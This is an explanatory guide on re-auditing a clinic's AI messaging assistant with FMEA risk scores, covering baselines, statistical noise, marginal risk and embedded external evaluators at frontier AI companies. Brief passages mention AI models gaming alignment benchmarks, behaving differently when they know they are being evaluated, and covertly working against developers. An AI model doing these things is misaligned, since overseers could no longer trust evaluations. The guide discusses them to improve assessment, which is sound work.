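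Amodei has proposed federal legislation that would add outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. With a speed limit, a regulator would not need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but would still have to measure how fast AI is improving. METR needed Anthropic's private data to reach its figure of 1.97, and even with that data the researchers couldn't agree whether the company had crossed its threshold.

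## Using earlier scores as the baseline for a later audit

A year after its first audit, the clinic has switched to a newer model and added software that highlights possible urgent symptoms in patients' messages. The assessors now rate the missed urgent symptom 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection. Its RPN is 54, a third of the original 162 (9 × 3 × 6). The clinic has to check that the two scores measure the same thing before it reports a fall in risk.

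### What to keep from the first audit

Later assessors can only repeat what the earlier ones wrote down or saved. The clinic should freeze seven things when it finishes an audit:

| Item | What the clinic keeps | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, its instructions, the record search and the clinicians' checking procedure | Running the old and new systems side by side |
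| Failure modes | Each row, with its cause, its effect and what counts as a failure | Noticing that someone has split, merged or dropped a row |
| Anchors | The rates and effects behind each rating | Checking that a 3 still means 25 to 49 drafts in 10,000 |
| Evidence | The count or guess behind each rating, with its date | Telling a better system from a better estimate |
| Tests | The messages, the marking rules and the drafts themselves | Repeating the test, or marking the old drafts again |
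| Assessors | Who rated what, and each person's own ratings | Finding out whether people have become more lenient |
| Traffic | Messages and patients per month, by group, and drafts per clinician per hour | Turning a rate into a number of patients |

The system version has to include the software around the model as well as the model itself. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that the software around an AI agent can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She adds that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The clinic doesn't have these, and its supplier may withdraw the old model. The clinic should save the drafts from every test and ask the supplier to keep the old version running for a few months after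 each change.

The raw evidence behind an earlier score matters as much as the score. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". If Anthropic left blanks out of the next survey's results, the share of "no" answers could change even if nobody had changed their mind. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. If a register recorded only that METR agreed the risk was very low, later auditors wouldn't know that its agreement depended partly on evidence from outside the report.

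### When to audit again

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for a re-audit, but a system can change the day after an audit. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses both dates and events. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must review the framework at least every 12 months and update it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI also expects to update it as legal requirements change.

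Developers often assess a model just before release, which can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public can use it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoids this problem by assessing whole companies, using the most capable internal models they share with METR. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company has released a model.

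An assessment can also specify which changes it already covers. Anthropic argued in a 2025 pilot report that its assessment applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR. The clinic could likewise decide that a new screen layout doesn't require another audit, but that any of these does:

- a new model or new instructions for it
- a new power, such as sending replies without a clinician
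- a new group of patients, or twice as many messages
- an incident in which a patient came to harm
- a failure count well above the expected number

The last trigger needs a numerical threshold. At the first audit, clinicians missed two wrong doses a month. If the clinic investigated whenever it found three or more, it would have a false alarm about one month in three, because counts vary by chance. With a threshold of six, it would have a false alarm about once in five years, but would usually take several months to detect a real doubling of the rate. The clinic could check more replies when the monthly count reaches three and run a full audit when it reaches six.

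Medical device makers already have to watch for problems after a product goes on sale. Raji and colleagues describe this "post-market surveillance" and warn that complex systems tend to drift towards unsafe conditions unless people watch them constantly. At the clinic, this could happen if clinicians start reading drafts less carefully after months of seeing good ones.

### How to rescore

The clinic's assessors can rescore the system in this order:

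1. Run the saved tests on the new system, and run them again on the old one if it is still available.
2. Rate the original failure modes in the new system with the original anchors.
3. Rate the old system again without looking at the earlier ratings.
4. If the anchors or tests have changed, score the old system both ways.
5. List new failure modes separately.
6. Report rates and monthly totals next to the scores.

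Rating the old system again shows whether the assessors' scoring has changed, as it did for many users in the CVSS study within nine months. If the clinic's assessors now give the old system 9, 3 and 5, its RPN is 135, and they should compare the new system's 54 with 135 rather than with the earlier 162.

When the scale or test changes, scoring the old system on both versions keeps that change from being mistaken for a change in risk. Suppose the old system failed 12 of 1,000 messages in the clinic's original test, and the new system fails 15 in a harder one. If the old system fails 30 messages in the harder test, the new system has half as many failures, even though 15 is more than the original 12. If the old system is gone, the clinic can run the new system on the original test instead.

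Assessors should list new failure modes separately, because they may have found them only by looking harder. Suppose the second audit adds two rows, one for prompt injection and one for the highlighting software breaking down. Adding their scores to the total would make the clinic look more dangerous even if only the audit had improved. The clinic should compare the original six failures' scores across the two audits, then say which of the new failures existed at the first audit and which came with the new software. It should also keep rows for failures it believes it has eliminated, since a later update could bring them back.

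### What the fall from 162 to 54 means

The clinic's original ratings were guesses. It later counted one missed urgent symptom in 10,000 drafts and found that clinicians let 40% of such errors through. Suppose the new system misses one in 100,000 and clinicians let 10% through. The clinic can then compare the two systems in several ways:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| RPN from the assessors' judgement | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 |
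| RPN from the counted rates | 9 × 1 × 7 = 63 | 9 × 1 × 5 = 45 |
| Chance per message that a missed symptom reaches a patient | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in a million |
| Messages per month | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Missed symptoms reaching patients per month | 0.4 | 1 |

The chance of harm per message falls fortyfold, but the RPN falls only to a third of its earlier value when scored by judgement, and drops by less than a third when scored by counting. The counted occurrence rating can't improve, because a rating of 1 covers every rate below ten drafts in 10,000. Comparing the old guess of 162 with the new counted score of 45 would be even worse, because it would mix a change of method with a change in risk.

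The last two rows show what happens if a hospital group adopts the assistant at all its clinics and traffic grows a hundredfold. Each message is much safer, but missed symptoms reach patients two and a half times as often. If one in 100 of these patients dies, the expected number of deaths rises from about one every 21 years to one every eight years.

If the number of patients also grows a hundredfold, each heart patient's yearly risk falls from 24 in a million to 0.6 in a million, well below the clinic's ceiling of 10 in a million. A patient deciding whether to use the service should look at that yearly risk, but a manager deciding how many staff should investigate incidents needs the monthly total.

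The fortyfold improvement is uncertain. The old rate was estimated from one missed symptom and could have been as low as 1 in 400,000, in which case the new model would be worse than the old one. The new rate is also hard to confirm, because the clinic would have to read about 300,000 drafts without finding a single miss to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. At two minutes a draft, that would take 10,000 hours.

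### Telling a change from noise

Small differences between test results are often due to chance. Suppose the clinic tests the assistant on 1,000 messages about prescriptions and finds 12 wrong doses. After an update, it tests another 1,000 and finds six. The failure rate has halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but a difference of six errors could still be chance.

To find the uncertainty in the 0.6-point fall, the clinic calculates the variance of each rate as p × (1 − p) ÷ 1,000, adds the two variances and takes the square root. This gives a standard error of 0.42 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.6, from about −0.2 to 1.4 points. The update may therefore have removed more than one wrong dose per 100 messages, or it may have made wrong doses slightly more common. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 1.2% to 0.6%, the clinic would need to test each version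 on about 3,900 messages.

Running both versions on the same messages can give a clearer answer. The clinic then compares only the messages where one version fails and the other doesn't. If the update fixes six errors and introduces none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. If it fixes ten and introduces four, the error totals are still 12 and six, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The clinic can only do this if it has saved the messages and the old drafts.

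Choosing the worst results for repair can also make a useless repair look effective. Suppose the clinic tests 50 failure modes on 1,000 messages each, and each failure really occurs in 1% of messages. The average count will be about ten, but the highest will probably be 17 or 18 by luck. If the clinic repairs that failure and tests again, the count will probably fall to about ten even if the repair did nothing. The clinic should test the unrepaired system again and use the new count as a fairer baseline.

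### Lower scores without lower risk

The easiest way to lower a score is to loosen its anchors. If the clinic widened the band for an occurrence rating of 2 from 10–24 drafts to 10–49, the missed symptom's original score would fall from 162 to 108. Assessors might make the change for a good reason, such as finding the old bands too narrow to use. Scoring the old system with both the old and new bands would show the effect of the change.

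Teams also give safeguards credit before testing them. The clinic's assessors lowered the detection rating from 6 to 3 because they expected the highlighting software to help. A 3 means clinicians miss 3% or 4% of the errors, but they missed 10%, which is a 5 under the anchors. Correcting that rating alone raises the new score from 54 to 90. The clinic should leave a detection rating unchanged until it has tested the safeguard with planted errors.

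Assessors who know about a repair may also expect an improvement, especially if they designed the repair. The clinic can reduce this bias by taking saved drafts from both versions, removing anything that identifies the version, and having staff mark them in random order. This works for counting errors but not for judging a whole process, because the assessors then have to know which safeguards exist.

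The AI can also do better on a test without becoming safer. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. A fixed test is therefore useful for comparison but becomes less trustworthy over time. The clinic should add a fresh sample of real messages at each audit. If the new version improves on the saved messages but not on fresh ones, it has probably learned to do well on the test without becoming safer.

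### A hospital before and after an FMEA

A hospital study unrelated to AI shows how much a before-and-after comparison can establish. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a teaching hospital in eastern China handles frozen sections, which are tissue samples that a pathologist examines while the patient is still in surgery. Staff had to deliver each sample to the pathology department within five minutes of handover.

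A team of nurses, a surgeon, a pathology technologist and an IT engineer mapped the process and picked the four failures with the highest RPNs. Incomplete or mismatched records scored 315 and late transport 288. Two labelling errors, such as naming the wrong side of the body, scored 280 each. In January 2026 the hospital introduced a separate route for these samples, barcode scanning, standard checks, staff training and live monitoring.

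Liu and colleagues compared all 238 samples from the three months before the change with all 247 from the three months after:

| Outcome | Before | After | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered within five minutes | 192 of 238 (80.7%) | 243 of 247 (98.4%) | 17.7 points (12.5 to 23.0) |
| Complete and consistent record | 179 of 238 (75.2%) | 245 of 247 (99.2%) | 24.0 points (18.4 to 29.6) |
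| Staff satisfied with the process | 44 of 62 (71.0%) | 59 of 62 (95.2%) | 24.2 points (not calculated) |

The share of late deliveries fell from 19.3% to 1.6%, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. Liu and colleagues don't report new RPNs for the period afterwards, but the counts are a much better measure of what changed.

However, the method of measurement also changed. Data from the earlier period came from paper registers and checklists, while most of the later timing could come from scanners. A handwritten time can easily be a minute or two out, which matters when the limit is five minutes. Records also needed timestamps to count as complete, and the new system adds those automatically. Some of the improvement in records may therefore come from the system filling in fields that staff used to leave blank, rather than from fewer mix-ups. Using paper and barcodes together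 for a few weeks would have shown how much the change of method mattered.

The study can't show that the FMEA caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group, the staff knew about the project, and all the changes started together. A team that had just bought barcode scanners might have done as well. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure specimen errors or harm to patients, so the study provides little evidence about the two labelling failures, which had the highest severity.

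For a stronger comparison, the clinic could randomly assign each incoming message to the old or new assistant for a month. The clinic would then test both versions with the same kinds of patients and the same tired clinicians. If the old version had a known dangerous fault, the clinic should compare the versions on saved messages instead.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, so changing the baseline changes the measured risk. Suppose the clinic accepts any update that misses at most 10% more symptoms than the version before it. After ten such updates, the rate of missed symptoms could be 2.6 times the original, although every update met the rule. Testing probably wouldn't reveal the trend, because a 10% increase turns 12 failures in 1,000 into about 13, which is far too small a difference to detect.

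The clinic should also compare each new version with the first one it audited, which would show the total change since then. It still needs its fixed ceiling of 10 in a million, because the original system may have been too dangerous to serve as a standard.

A rival's product is an even less reliable baseline. Suppose two companies each release a model that could help criminals carry out 50 extra attacks a year, and the criminals need only one of the models. Withdrawing either model alone would prevent no attacks, because the criminals would use the other. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero when the other is the baseline, even though together they add 50 attacks a year. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold avoided this problem by using a world without generative AI as the baseline.

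The choice of baseline also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. METR found that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as during the baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Part of the apparent increase may come from relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

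If an auditor in October 2027 used the previous 12 months as the baseline and the pace had stayed the same, the factor would be 1. The auditor could then report "no acceleration" even though progress was still happening at twice its old speed.

Marginal comparison still has a strong case, because a decision can only affect the difference between its options. Refusing to release a model that explains only what any library book does makes nobody safer. An update that halves the number of missed symptoms is worth installing even if the rate stays above the clinic's ceiling, since rejecting it would leave patients with the worse version. Comparisons are also often easier to measure than absolute rates. If a monitor misses half of each version's failures, both measured rates will be too low, but the ratio between them will still be accurate.

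As the clinic's traffic has grown, the number of symptoms missed by the assistant that reach patients has risen from 0.4 to one a month. But if clinicians working alone miss a symptom in one of every 20,000 messages, they would make 50 such errors in a million messages. On that assumption, expanding the service prevents far more harm than it causes.

An audit should therefore compare the system's risk with that of the previous version, the first audited version and doing without the system, and also give an absolute estimate. The comparison with the previous version can be used to decide whether to install an update, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether the whole service is safe enough.

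### Who may rescore a system

People who know the old scores understand the system best, but they may want to show progress. At the clinic, the original assessors could rate both versions again, and someone who had no part in the repairs could run the tests and mark the results. An outside assessor could then repeat a sample of the ratings and check that the anchors are unchanged.

Frontier developers began giving outsiders much more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the company they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

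In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes those of the others:

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
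| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, with access like that of its own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings but decides what falls into the categories it may redact |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; may publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
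| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of internal alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

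A reviewer's access to private material can still change what the public learns. According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated its acceleration at just below a factor of two in the private version of its August report, which METR could read, and considered a figure above two plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two".

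Redactions make it harder to use these assessments as baselines. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but another assessor can't recalculate the result without the missing data. Transluce's restriction has a similar effect, because outsiders will have no published baseline for a model that OpenAI never releases. However, Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could privately compare that model with its successor.

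The developers also choose who assesses them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also stop the same people from applying the same standards to both companies. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

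Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access. The added access will make the results harder to compare with the pilot's. If the later assessment finds more failures, OpenAI's tests may have become worse, or Transluce may have been able to see more. To separate the two, Transluce could first repeat the pilot's checks with the pilot's access, then report what the additional access revealed.
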